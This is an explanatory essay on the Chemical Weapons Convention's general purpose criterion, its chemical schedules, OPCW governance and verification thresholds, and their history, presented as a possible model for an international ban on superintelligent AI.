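# The general purpose criterion and the chemical schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and their use as a model for banning dangerous AI

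## What the Convention bans and how it is enforced

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 193 states have renounced chemical weapons, agreed to destroy any they held, and opened parts of their chemical industries to international inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the treaty. The ban rests on the general purpose criterion (unrelated to "general-purpose AI"), under which a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Routine checks rely mostly on three lists, called schedules, in an annex to the treaty. They name the chemicals that states must report and inspectors may examine. This design is relevant to AI because a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks,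 would also have to ban something broad while checking something narrow enough to observe.

### Why chemical weapons are hard to define

The Convention defines three kinds of thing as chemical weapons: toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions and devices specifically designed to release them, and equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions. Each counts on its own, so an empty shell built to carry nerve agent is a chemical weapon, and so is the agent in a drum at another site. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* describes the common picture of a bomb or shell full of poison as technically correct, but covering only a small part of what the Convention prohibits.

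The Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its chemical action on life processes. A precursor is any chemical reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical. These definitions cover many chemicals that nobody wants to ban. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide have also served as war gases, and manufacturers use them to make ordinary commercial products. Fentanyl is a hospital painkiller, but it can incapacitate or kill a room full of people if dispersed in the air.

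Banning all toxic chemicals would shut down much of the chemical industry, while banning only those without civil uses, such as the nerve agent sarin, would leave the main gases used as weapons in 1915 legal. Under the Convention, whether a tank of chlorine is lawful depends on what its owner intends to do with it, which nobody can tell by examining the tank. The type and quantity of a chemical help show intent, since a stock far larger than any plausible civil need is evidence of some other plan. The Convention permits peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine, as well as protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not exploit toxicity, and law enforcement.

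### The treaty and its record

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war. The Convention also bans the steps that make its use possible. Article I, in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* edition of the text, binds each party "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations for using them, or to help anyone else do these things. *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, written when the United States was considering ratification, explains that the ban on use includes retaliation. Parties must also destroy the weapons and production plants they have, and they may not use riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare.

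The Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, 193 states have ratified it. Four members of the United Nations have not: Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

The treaty's largest achievement is the destruction of the declared stockpiles. On 7 July 2023 a plant in Kentucky destroyed a sarin-filled rocket, the last munition in the American stockpile and the last of the stocks that any party had declared. The OPCW (2023) reported that it had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 metric tonnes since 1997. Eight states, including India, had declared these weapons, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The work finished 16 years late, since Article IV had called for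 it to be done by 2007, ten years after the treaty entered into force.

The 72,304 tonnes include only what states declared. A declaration is a state's own report to the OPCW of the chemicals, plants and activities that the Convention requires it to disclose, and a state can lie in one. Syria joined in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the weapons it declared. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), Fernando Arias, then its head, reported that Syria's first declaration had been inaccurate and incomplete and that the former government had deliberately left out important parts of its programme. More weapons were found after that government fell. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42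 previously undeclared aerial bombs in August 2026. Arias also listed documented uses of chemical weapons in recent years in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the United Kingdom. The tonnage is therefore strong evidence that the system can get rid of weapons governments admit to having, but much weaker evidence that it can find hidden ones.

Destroying old stocks does not prevent new ones from being made. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes how such weapons could return. A state programme, a terrorist group or a lone individual might convert an existing chemical plant, or work on a smaller scale in a purpose-built laboratory or even a home. Now that the declared stockpiles are gone, much of the treaty's value depends on preventing this, which requires monitoring civil chemistry.

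### Who decides what

Three organs run the OPCW, and a board of scientists advises them. How they divide the work affects who can call a purpose illegitimate or add a chemical to a list.

The Conference of the States Parties is the highest organ. *Article VIII*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives every member one vote in the Conference, which normally meets once a year. The Conference adopts the budget, elects the Executive Council, appoints the Director-General and reviews compliance. Members seek consensus on matters of substance. If they cannot reach it, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and tries again for consensus. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, so no state has a veto. The Conference can also act against a member that breaks the rules, as it did in April 2021 when it suspended certain of Syria's rights and privileges in the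 organisation. About every five years it holds a special session to review how the treaty is working, and that review must take account of developments in science.

Between sessions, the Executive Council of 41 states supervises the work. Members serve two-year terms, and seats are divided by region: nine each for Africa and Asia, five for Eastern Europe, seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, ten for Western European and other states, and one that rotates between Asia and Latin America. As a rule, sixteen of the seats should go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, so the countries with most to lose from intrusive inspection have a guaranteed voice in supervising it.

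The Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to make decisions of substance, although in practice it has generally worked by consensus, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page. A member state that suspects another of a breach can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site in the suspected state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council, or 31 members, vote to stop it. When the Council has concerns about a state's compliance, it can ask the state to fix the problem by a set date, and it can also inform the other members or make recommendations to the Conference. In grave and urgent cases, it must take the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

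The Technical Secretariat does the daily work of inspecting sites and processing declarations. It is led by a Director-General, who serves a four-year term, renewable once. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. If inspectors come across doubts about compliance that they cannot resolve with the state concerned, the Secretariat must inform the Council, but it cannot open a case on its own initiative. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania, with support from Guinea-Bissau, asked Sudan through the Council for clarification about alleged chemical weapons use there. The Secretariat followed the reports, but Director-General Arias told the Conference that November that it had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more, so the matter remained with the member states.

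The Scientific Advisory Board is made up of independent experts, whom the Director-General appoints after consulting the member states. The OPCW's *The Scientific Advisory Board* describes a body drawn from 25 countries whose members serve up to two terms of three years. The Board has no vote, and its influence comes from applying legal definitions to actual substances. In 2014, for instance, it reviewed 59 chemicals in connection with states' declarations of riot control agents and concluded that only 17 met the treaty's definition. The Director-General can also set up temporary working groups of experts on particular subjects. One of these, working under the Board, reported on artificial intelligence in March 2026.

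### What is forbidden and what inspectors routinely check

The Convention's prohibitions and its routine checks differ in scope by design.

The second paragraph of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VI* covers both the ban and its enforcement. Each state must take the necessary measures to ensure that all toxic chemicals and precursors within its territory serve only permitted purposes. It also has a narrower duty to open to verification the chemicals on the three schedules, the facilities related to them, and certain other facilities. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, identifies these other facilities as plants that make "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals", a broad class of carbon compounds not on the schedules. Routine checks therefore extend somewhat beyond the schedules but fall far short of covering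 every toxic chemical.

The ban covers more chemicals than the routine inspections do. Sarin is on a schedule, and both cover it closely. Chlorine is on no schedule, so inspectors do not routinely check stocks of it, though using it to kill people is as unlawful as using sarin. The tear gas CS is also unscheduled, because the treaty defines riot control agents as chemicals that are not on any schedule. States must declare which riot control agents they hold, but they need not accept regular inspections of their stocks. Arias acknowledged in November 2025 that the Secretariat therefore cannot verify that police forces and armies use them only for riot control. By then, laboratories working for the OPCW had confirmed CS in grenade and soil samples that Ukraine collected along the front lines of its war with Russia.

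A challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use can concern any chemical, including those not routinely checked, but a government has to request it. Routine inspections take place whether or not anyone suspects a violation. The Secretariat planned 200 industry inspections for 2025 and is due to return to its full annual target of 241 in 2027. For everything routine inspections don't cover, the ban relies first on each state's own laws and police. In November 2025, 131 parties had comprehensive legislation to implement the Convention, while 62 had partial measures or none.

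Two terms will help in comparing this arrangement with others. A purpose-based prohibition is a ban that depends on what a thing is for rather than what it is. Input-based verification means checking compliance by watching the materials or resources that the banned activity needs. Suppose a country forbids people to distil spirits at home or to keep any equipment or ingredients for doing so. This is a purpose-based prohibition, because a copper still is lawful if it is kept for making perfume but not if it is kept for making brandy. The police cannot look into every kitchen, so they use input-based verification and require wholesalers to report large sales of sugar. The reports will include a jam factory every month, though it has done nothing wrong, and will miss a farmer who illegally distils a few bottles from the plums in the orchard.

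The Convention's checks only partly resemble the sugar reports, because the schedules list finished warfare agents as well as their precursors. But the same two kinds of error occur, since honest companies bear the burden of reporting and routine checks may miss a weapon-maker who uses a chemical that isn't on the schedules.

People who study the Convention disagree about whether the general purpose criterion or the schedules matter more. Some emphasize the criterion because it extends the ban to what the Senate report calls "all known, unknown and future toxic chemicals". They see the schedules as an administrative aid that could be shorter or longer without changing what is illegal. Others think the schedules matter more because companies can only report, and inspectors can only look for, what someone has specified in advance, and they consider a ban that nobody can check little more than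 a promise. There is a similar disagreement about AI. Supporters of the chemical model think a treaty could forbid superintelligence in broad terms and make the ban checkable by limiting inputs such as computing power. Doubters reply that the analogy fails on the most important point, because chemists can usually establish what a substance does to the body, while developers may not know what an AI system can do until they have built it. They add that a dangerous system could come from a project with an entirely peaceful purpose.

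## The case for defining a weapon by its purpose

Julian Perry Robinson, who trained in chemistry and law and had studied chemical warfare policy since the 1960s, held that the Convention bans certain purposes for which people might want chemicals, rather than chemical weapons as such. His *Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex*, written for a British parliamentary inquiry in 2000, gives the negotiators' two main reasons for this approach. Many chemicals are useful in both war and peace, so a treaty could forbid only some of their applications. A list of banned substances would also have reflected only the chemistry known at the time, and new discoveries would eventually have made it outdated.

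John Walker worked in the British Foreign Office's arms control research unit from 1985 to 2020. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (2022), he counts the general purpose criterion among the negotiators' key achievements because it made the Convention "future proof" against new discoveries. He adds that the negotiators developed the schedules to apply verification measures, not to define the treaty's scope. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders also consider the criterion central to the treaty. Their case begins with the wording of Article II.

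### How Article II works

The Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, had that wording in place by the summer of 1992. Paragraph 1(a) of its *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) classes toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

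The convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. If the negotiators had instead made every chemical permitted until somebody proved a warlike purpose, any gap in the evidence would have favoured the holder. The definition does not specify who must prove what in a dispute, but it leaves a government with a large unexplained stock in a weak position.

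Paragraph 2 defines a toxic chemical by what it does to the body. The harm must come from chemical action on life processes, which excludes blast, burns and radiation. Temporary incapacitation is enough, so tear gas is a toxic chemical. The definition applies regardless of origin or method of production, so it covers poisons from plants, animals and bacteria as well as synthetic chemicals. In a bracketed note below the definition, the drafters added that the schedules list the toxic chemicals they had identified "for the application of verification measures", which supports Walker's point about the schedules.

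The definition of a precursor is wider still. A complicated molecule may be made from very ordinary industrial materials, so a great many chemical plants hold precursors. *The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention* (Perry Robinson and Meselson, 1993) puts the number of known toxic chemicals and precursors at many millions, while the schedules named 29 individual chemicals and 14 families. Definitions this broad would be absurd in an ordinary ban, but they are workable here because the purpose test exempts almost everything they cover.

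Paragraph 9 lists four categories of permitted purposes. The broadest covers civil uses and ends with the open phrase "other peaceful purposes". A narrower category covers purposes directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, so a military laboratory may keep a little nerve agent to test gas masks. The third covers other military uses, and it allows an army to keep a poisonous rocket fuel because the army wants the fuel for its thrust. The fourth is law enforcement, including domestic riot control, and states disagree about how much it permits.

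The Convention's definition depends on a list of reasons for having a chemical. This list should go out of date more slowly than a list of chemicals, because chemists make new compounds all the time, while people rarely think of a completely new reason for wanting a poison.

The same reasoning applies to factories. Parties must destroy their chemical weapons production facilities, which under paragraph 8 include plants that made the warfare agents on Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list. They also include any plant designed, built or used since 1946 to make another chemical that has a weapons use but no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned. Plants with a capacity below one tonne are exempt. A state that made an unlisted warfare agent on a military scale would therefore have to destroy the factory as well as the stock.

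### What "types and quantities" adds

If paragraph 1(a) exempted chemicals based on their intended purpose alone, a government could answer any accusation by saying its intentions were peaceful. The paragraph also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with that purpose, which gives outsiders something to examine.

In a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996), the Harvard law professor Abram Chayes, Meselson and R. Justin Smith imagined a state with a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with a riot control agent, and compared it with each of the permitted purposes. The shells had no industrial, agricultural or medical use. Protection might justify a small number, to train troops to operate amid gas, but not a stockpile. They saw no other military use that would not amount to using gas as a method of warfare,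 and no legitimate use for such shells in policing. The shells were therefore chemical weapons, and reaching that conclusion did not require knowing what the state's generals intended. The example also gives "type" a broad meaning that includes the form in which a chemical is kept, since police forces may lawfully hold the same chemical in hand grenades.

Phosgene is a harder case because industry needs it in bulk, for example to make polycarbonate, the hard clear plastic in spectacle lenses and car headlamps. Suppose a polycarbonate maker uses 10,000 tonnes of phosgene a year and gets 2.5 tonnes of plastic from each tonne. These figures and those in the table are invented.

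| | Fits plastics production | Points to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Phosgene in fixed tanks, piped to the reactors | Phosgene in small sealed containers that no step of the process requires |
| Quantity | 30 tonnes, about a day's supply | 900 tonnes, about a month's supply, with no orders for plastic to explain it |
| Customers | Lens and headlamp makers, who buy 25,000 tonnes of plastic a year | An army depot, which takes delivery of the phosgene itself |
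| Equipment | Reactors and leak alarms that match the plant's output | A line for filling shells |

The 900 tonnes alone would not settle the matter. The reactors might have broken down and left the phosgene unused, in which case the maintenance log and order book should show this. If the firm's records showed that it had consumed 10,000 tonnes of phosgene but made only 20,000 tonnes of plastic, which takes 8,000, it would have to account for the other 2,000. Deliveries to an army depot would be much harder to explain, and a line for filling shells with phosgene would itself count as a chemical weapons production facility under paragraph 8.

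Customers and equipment are evidence of the holder's purpose, but paragraph 1(a) does not mention them. It does make type and quantity conditions in their own right. If the manager secretly promises the ordinary 30 tonnes to a militia, the stock becomes a chemical weapon because its holder no longer intends a permitted purpose, even though nothing in the plant has changed. If the owner means no harm but keeps 900 tonnes with no prospect of making plastic from it, that stock is also a weapon on a literal reading, because the quantity fits no permitted purpose. A sensible regulator would probably order the firm to get rid of the surplus before accusing anyone of a crime.

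The test measures how well a stock fits its purpose, not how dangerous it is. The plastics maker may lawfully keep thirty tonnes of phosgene, even though that amount could kill many people.

### From Washington to Geneva

The criterion grew out of repeated failures to control the chemicals themselves. As early as 1920, René Viviani, the French delegate to the League of Nations, argued that nobody could prevent the use of poison gas without preventing its manufacture, and that preventing manufacture would be even harder for gas than for guns and ammunition (quoted in Zanders 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*).

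The following year the United States convened a conference of naval powers in Washington, where a subcommittee considered gas. On 6 January 1922 it concluded that governments could not prohibit, restrict or supervise research that might discover new war gases. It also concluded that they could not restrict the manufacture of any particular gas, because several had large and growing peacetime uses. Some delegates thought laws might limit the quantities produced, but the majority considered even that impracticable. The subcommittee supported only a ban on gassing cities and other large groups of noncombatants, which would still have allowed armies to use gas against each other.

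The American delegation overruled its own experts and secured a flat ban on use. The ban was part of a treaty that never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines. But nobody had answered the subcommittee's argument about manufacture. Zanders's explanation, in *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an article on his research website The Trench, is that the delegates had only a limited understanding of what they wanted to control, whether battlefield use, stockpiles, production capacity or something else, and so could not tell which definition would serve their aim.

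At a 1925 conference on the arms trade, the American senator Theodore Burton proposed to ban exports of gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". This wording defined the banned gases by their purpose, but the conference's technical committee could not see how to apply it. Zanders recounts in The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) that the scientists the committee consulted described the materials of chemical warfare as everyday industrial goods. One of them, André Mayer of the Collège de France, saw very little difference between making medicines and making war gases. Countries without a chemical industry also objected that an export ban would leave them defenceless against countries that had one.

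The conference dropped the trade ban and adopted the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits only use. Burton had wanted more, but in Zanders's account the Protocol supplied the legal foundation that earlier attempts had lacked. Once international law condemned chemical warfare, drafters could begin to separate production for that unlawful purpose from production for ordinary trade.

At the League of Nations' disarmament conference, which opened in 1932, a special committee of fourteen states, with Mayer among the French representatives, had to decide what counted as a chemical weapon. The League's *Report to the General Commission* (1932) records the committee's view that chemical substances "only become means of warfare through the use which is made of them". The committee used harm to living creatures as its test and refused to list categories of substances by composition, because it wanted a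 definition that would also cover substances "which might be discovered subsequently". It also declined to exempt the milder gases, since any ranking by harmfulness would need constant revision, and soldiers who confused one gas with another might accuse an enemy falsely but in good faith. The report already contains most of the Convention's definition of a toxic chemical.

The League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933) moved from banning the use of chemical weapons to banning all preparations for chemical warfare, in peace as well as in war. It prohibited anyone from making, trading or possessing substances suited only to chemical warfare, except in the quantities needed for protective experiments, medical research and laboratory work. Substances that also had peaceful uses were unlawful only if the holder had them "with intent" to use them against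 an enemy. The draft applied its purpose and quantity tests to different substances, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention applies both to every toxic chemical. Zanders regards the draft treaty that the disarmament conference considered as the first complete statement of the general purpose criterion, but the conference broke up without adopting it.

The idea next appeared in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. According to Perry Robinson, the chemical negotiators copied the idea from there, but they also altered it. The biological rule depends on whether a stock has a peaceful justification, and it does not use the word "intended". The chemical rule adds intention, so the plastics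 maker's 30 tonnes can become a weapon without any change in type or quantity. The chemical treaty also lists its permitted purposes in more detail and includes law enforcement. It has schedules and inspectors, which the biological treaty lacks.

Agreement on the chemical text took another twenty years. The negotiators in Geneva worked from a "rolling text", a joint draft with disputed passages in brackets. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), the online edition of a guide the UN Institute for Disarmament Research produced during the talks, describes the main stages. In 1984 the negotiators settled the basic structure, using an American draft treaty. After that they changed the layout of the main articles little, but heavily revised the technical annexes and added new ones. States agreed on the full text in September 1992.

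### Does the criterion keep the ban current?

Chemical agents developed after 1932 support Walker's claim that the definition is future proof. If the League's experts had listed every war gas known that year, they would have omitted the first nerve agents, which came out of German pesticide research some years later. They would also have missed the V-agents, another group of nerve agents from the mid-1950s, and incapacitating agents such as BZ, whose manufacture was standard by the early 1960s, according to UNIDIR. The formula the committee adopted covers all of these without amendment because they all harm the human organism.

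Lists also go out of date by banning too much, as the committee pointed out later that year. The League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932) warns that any list would soon need changing, either because ordinary research had produced new poisons or because an old one had found a peaceful use. The experts at the 1925 conference had already come across products that factories first made only for war and farmers later adopted. A ban on named substances would have kept such products from farmers until diplomats amended it. A purpose test allows farmers to hold them for farming without an amendment.

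The criterion covers new chemicals, but not kinds of harm that the drafters left out. A weapon falls within the ban only if it harms people or animals through chemical action, so harm to plants is outside the definition. In 1932 the committee thought that it need not mention plants, because in practice any substance that damaged them would also harm people or animals, or make the plants themselves harmful. Three decades later the United States sprayed herbicides over large areas of Indochina to remove cover and destroy crops, and argued that these were not chemical weapons. The Convention's preamble recognises that other rules of international law prohibit herbicides as a method of warfare, but a herbicide with no effect on people or animals would not be a toxic chemical under Article II.

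A definition based on purpose also covers new poisons that governments haven't yet noticed, but it can lose much of its force if governments act as though only the listed chemicals matter. In *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, Graham Pearson (2002) of the University of Bradford reported on a NATO workshop where 41 specialists discussed advances in chemistry, five years after the treaty entered into force. He wrote that the schedules "never could be" comprehensive, and that the criterion was becoming more important as laboratories created new biologically active compounds, some of them likely to be highly toxic. He also noted an "unfortunate trend" since 1997 towards narrowing the Convention's scope.

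### Hard to prove, easy to deny

The main objection to the criterion, that intent is hard to establish, is almost as old as the criterion itself. In November 1932 the disarmament conference sent its special committee a list of questions, one of which described a system very close to the modern one. Manufacture, imports and stocks would be free in principle, and only the intention of using substances for chemical warfare would be unlawful. The conference asked what facts could reveal that intention and suggested three possible signs: government intervention in industry, abnormally large output and abnormal stocks.

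The committee concluded that a ban on preparing for chemical warfare, leaving aside its moral value, would have little practical effect. A government might support its chemical industry to supply farmers with fertiliser or mills with dye, and this would increase its capacity for war whether or not it intended to. A large stock of a common industrial poison could indicate preparation for war if other facts supported that reading, but "taken by itself, it would not constitute a proof". The committee also doubted that ceilings on stocks would work. Demand changes with fashions in dyes and sudden outbreaks of parasites, and even manufacturers with every reason to keep stocks low misjudge it, so any ceiling would have to be too high to catch anyone.

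Defenders of the criterion can answer part of this from the text. Paragraph 1(a) requires a holder's stocks to be consistent with the purpose that holder claims, rather than setting a ceiling on them, and an investigator can compare the claimed purpose with the holder's sales, orders and machinery. The committee itself allowed that the facts would be clear in one case, where a government had substances made for its own account that were believed to have no use except chemical warfare. It thought such a government "could be called upon to prove the legitimacy of its action". The Convention's definition creates a similar expectation for every toxic chemical by treating it as a weapon unless the exception applies.

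A list would not remove the difficulty either. It would have to either include phosgene, which would burden the plastics industry, or omit it, which would leave a war gas legal. The 1932 committee was just as pessimistic about banning substances with no peaceful use, because a state with a chemical industry could quickly make them from ordinary materials. Its doubts therefore apply to any ban on preparing for chemical warfare and give no particular reason to prefer a list.

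Perry Robinson's own defence of the definition rests on his view that the treaty was meant to state a norm, reaffirm an old taboo against poison, and give governments a basis for organising action against a violator. He did not expect it to stop chemical armament by itself. On this view, the definition is useful even when nobody can prove intent in advance. If a defector brings out documents, or a poison is found in victims' blood, the culprit cannot reply that the substance was never on a list.

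For peacetime enforcement against unlisted chemicals, he looked mainly to the national authorities, the government offices that each party must set up to implement the Convention. A national authority can work with police and prosecutors and obtain company records without a diplomatic dispute. This approach works well when the suspect is a firm or a terrorist group, but poorly when the suspect is the government, because the authority would then be investigating its own employer.

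Even within those limits, governments fell short in applying the criterion. Perry Robinson called it "absolutely vital to the future of the treaty", but he conceded that applying it was neither easy nor costless. He thought no other country matched Britain's efforts, yet the British authority's annual report for 1998 did not expressly mention the criterion. He suggested that governments might take the duty too lightly because the danger did not seem immediate.

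The Biological Weapons Convention gives the best evidence of how the criterion fares without lists or inspectors. Its parties could do little more than consult one another and lodge complaints. By the mid-1980s, Perry Robinson wrote, persuasive evidence of Soviet violations was accumulating, and revelations about an Iraqi programme followed. Some officials in the Reagan administration became attracted to the idea of abandoning the treaty. Article I plainly made a germ weapons programme illegal, so the definition was not at fault, but the parties had no routine way of finding such a programme. When the negotiators in Geneva borrowed the definition for chemicals, they added schedules and an inspectorate.

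## The case for lists: how the schedules make the ban checkable

An inspector at a chemical plant can measure what a tank contains and how much of it there is, but not what the owner intends to do with it. The purpose test in Article II therefore depends on background facts about the plant. For example, a large stock of phosgene looks odd only to someone who knows how much the plant usually keeps. Somebody has to gather such facts routinely, before anyone suspects a violation. Article II covers many millions of toxic chemicals and precursors, too many to monitor this way, so the three schedules identify the ones worth monitoring.

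Companies need lists so that they know what to report. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes a national authority that collects information from about 350 organisations each year. If its forms asked which chemicals somebody might want as a weapon, cautious firms would report everything they stock and the rest would report nothing. If a form asks how many tonnes of a listed chemical a site made, there is one right answer, and an inspector can check it later. Britain also requires a licence to produce, possess or use certain very toxic chemicals, and the licensing office needs a list of them. Licensing also helps in court, because a prosecutor who finds that someone has sarin without a licence does not have to prove what they wanted it for.

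Customs officers have less time than licensing officials and usually know less chemistry. The Madhya Pradesh government's *Reference Guidelines on Chemicals* explains that the Handbook on Chemicals, an index of scheduled chemicals, now includes customs codes for all of them. Officers can compare the code on a shipping document with the index, even though they cannot judge what the importer plans to do with the chemical.

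Lists also make inspection less insulting. If inspectors visited a plant only when they doubted its owner's intentions, every visit would be an accusation, and governments would resist inspections. Under the schedules, inspectors can visit a plant because it produced more than a set tonnage or because it was selected at random, and neither reason implies anyone has done wrong.

### How the schedules sort chemicals

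The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists the factors states must weigh when they consider putting a chemical on a schedule, but it gives no scoring system. Most of the factors concern either how useful the chemical would be to someone making weapons or how much it is needed by legitimate industry.

Schedule 1 is for chemicals with great military value and almost no civil value. One criterion for listing a chemical is a history as a weapon. Another is that it poses a "high risk" because it closely resembles a chemical already on the schedule, is poisonous enough and otherwise suitable for use as a weapon, or could be used in the last stage of making a Schedule 1 agent. A third is that it has "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Sarin, sulfur mustard and the plant poison ricin are on Schedule 1.

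The guidelines for Schedule 2 refer to chemicals that pose a "significant risk" and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. For Schedule 3 they refer to chemicals that have served as weapons or pose "a risk", and that industry may make in large quantities. The wording also weakens across the three schedules, from properties that "would" enable a chemical's use as a weapon in Schedule 1 to "could" in Schedule 2 and "might" in Schedule 3.

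The schedules are therefore "roughly based on the degree of commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare", according to guidance from the UK government (2016), rather than on how deadly each chemical is. Phosgene caused a large share of the gas deaths of the First World War, but it is on Schedule 3 because industry needs so much of it. Its makers could accept only lighter checks, because the rules for Schedule 1 allow a whole country to hold only one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, which would make phosgene useless to industry. The same reason applies if a critic calls the schedules backwards because the chemicals that are easiest to buy get the lightest checks.

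Each schedule lists toxic chemicals in part A and precursors in part B. If the schedules left out precursors, a government could stockpile ingredients without reporting them and make the agent shortly before a war. The Schedule 1 guidelines cover precursors used in the final stage of production "regardless of whether this stage takes place in facilities, in munitions or elsewhere". This wording includes binary weapons, which keep two less dangerous ingredients apart inside a shell and mix them in flight.

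Schedule 3 reaches further back along the supply chain, since its guidelines also cover chemicals important for making Schedule 2 precursors. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) illustrates the chain with sulfur mustard. The finished agent is on Schedule 1, its precursor thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2, and another chemical used in its production is on Schedule 3. In general, chemicals further from the finished weapon have more legitimate users, and a firm can make more of them before it has to declare them.

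Some entries name a single substance, such as thiodiglycol. Others cover a family of related chemicals by describing a common core and listing the groups of atoms that may attach to it. Under the Annex, every combination of the listed groups counts as scheduled unless the entry exempts it. A single entry that allowed ten groups at each of three positions would cover 1,000 chemicals, including many that nobody had ever made.

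The original schedules had only 43 entries, but by the end of 2023 states had declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page from India's National Authority (NACWC). Entries that cover whole families of chemicals therefore partly answer the complaint that lists include only known chemicals. A weapon-maker who slightly alters a known nerve agent may well produce a chemical that Schedule 1 already covers.

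However, a member of a chemical family is harder to recognise than a chemical listed by name. NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* explains that one group of Schedule 2 chemicals counts as listed because of a particular chemical bond, whatever the rest of the molecule is. A purchasing manager cannot tell from an invoice whether a product contains that bond. The Handbook helps with chemicals that some state has already declared, but a firm that makes a new member of a family needs a chemist to interpret the entry. Families also include products of little military interest, such as some flame retardants, and their makers must report them.

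### What triggers a report or a visit

The Convention's Verification Annex sets a quantity above which a state must declare a site to the OPCW, and usually a higher one above which the OPCW may inspect it. The table gives these levels, which appear in *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty text. NACWC's *Thresholds* summarises the inspection levels. All quantities except the national ceiling are per year.

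| Category | Ceiling | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 1 tonne per country | All production, except in laboratories that make under 100 g for research or medicine | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, the one agent marked with an asterisk | None | Over 1 kg | Over 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other agents | None | Over 100 kg | Over 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | None | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes |
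| Schedule 3 | None | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | None | Over 200 tonnes in total at a site | Over 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | None | Over 30 tonnes of one chemical at a plant | Over 200 tonnes |

The asterisk marks BZ, the incapacitating agent. For Schedule 2, a site must count what it processes or consumes as well as what it produces, so customers report as well as manufacturers. For Schedule 3 and the unlisted chemicals, only production counts. The inspection levels for Schedule 2 are ten times the declaration levels, according to UK government guidance (2025), while for Schedule 3 the inspection level is less than seven times the declaration level. Some makers of unlisted chemicals don't have to report anything until they produce enough to be open to inspection.

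Unlike the other schedules, Schedule 1 limits what countries may have. The one-tonne ceiling applies to a country's total holdings at any one time and to the total it acquires in a year. A country may use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, a shorter list of purposes than Article II allows for other toxic chemicals. The laboratory exemption exists because some Schedule 1 chemicals have small medical uses. One of the nitrogen mustards, for example, was an early cancer drug. The exemption does not cover laboratories that make agents for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks.

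A hundred grams of nerve agent could still kill many people, but the exemption is tolerable because it lifts only the duties to declare and accept inspection. The ban itself has no minimum quantity, so even a gram of sarin intended for murder is a chemical weapon.

Outside Schedule 1, the quantities only trigger reports and inspections, so they avoid the problem that the League of Nations' experts saw in ceilings on stocks. A site that makes 11 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor has broken no rule, but it must report the production and may be inspected. The negotiators could therefore set the thresholds far below what a large manufacturer makes. Schedule 1 can have a ceiling because almost nobody has a lawful use for more.

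### Factories that could make something else

The last two rows of the table cover plants that make no listed chemical. A discrete organic chemical is roughly any carbon compound with its own name and formula, apart from a few simple kinds. Paints, medicines, pesticides and food additives all contain them. The Convention exempts sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives, which include most oil refineries, but the category is still very large.

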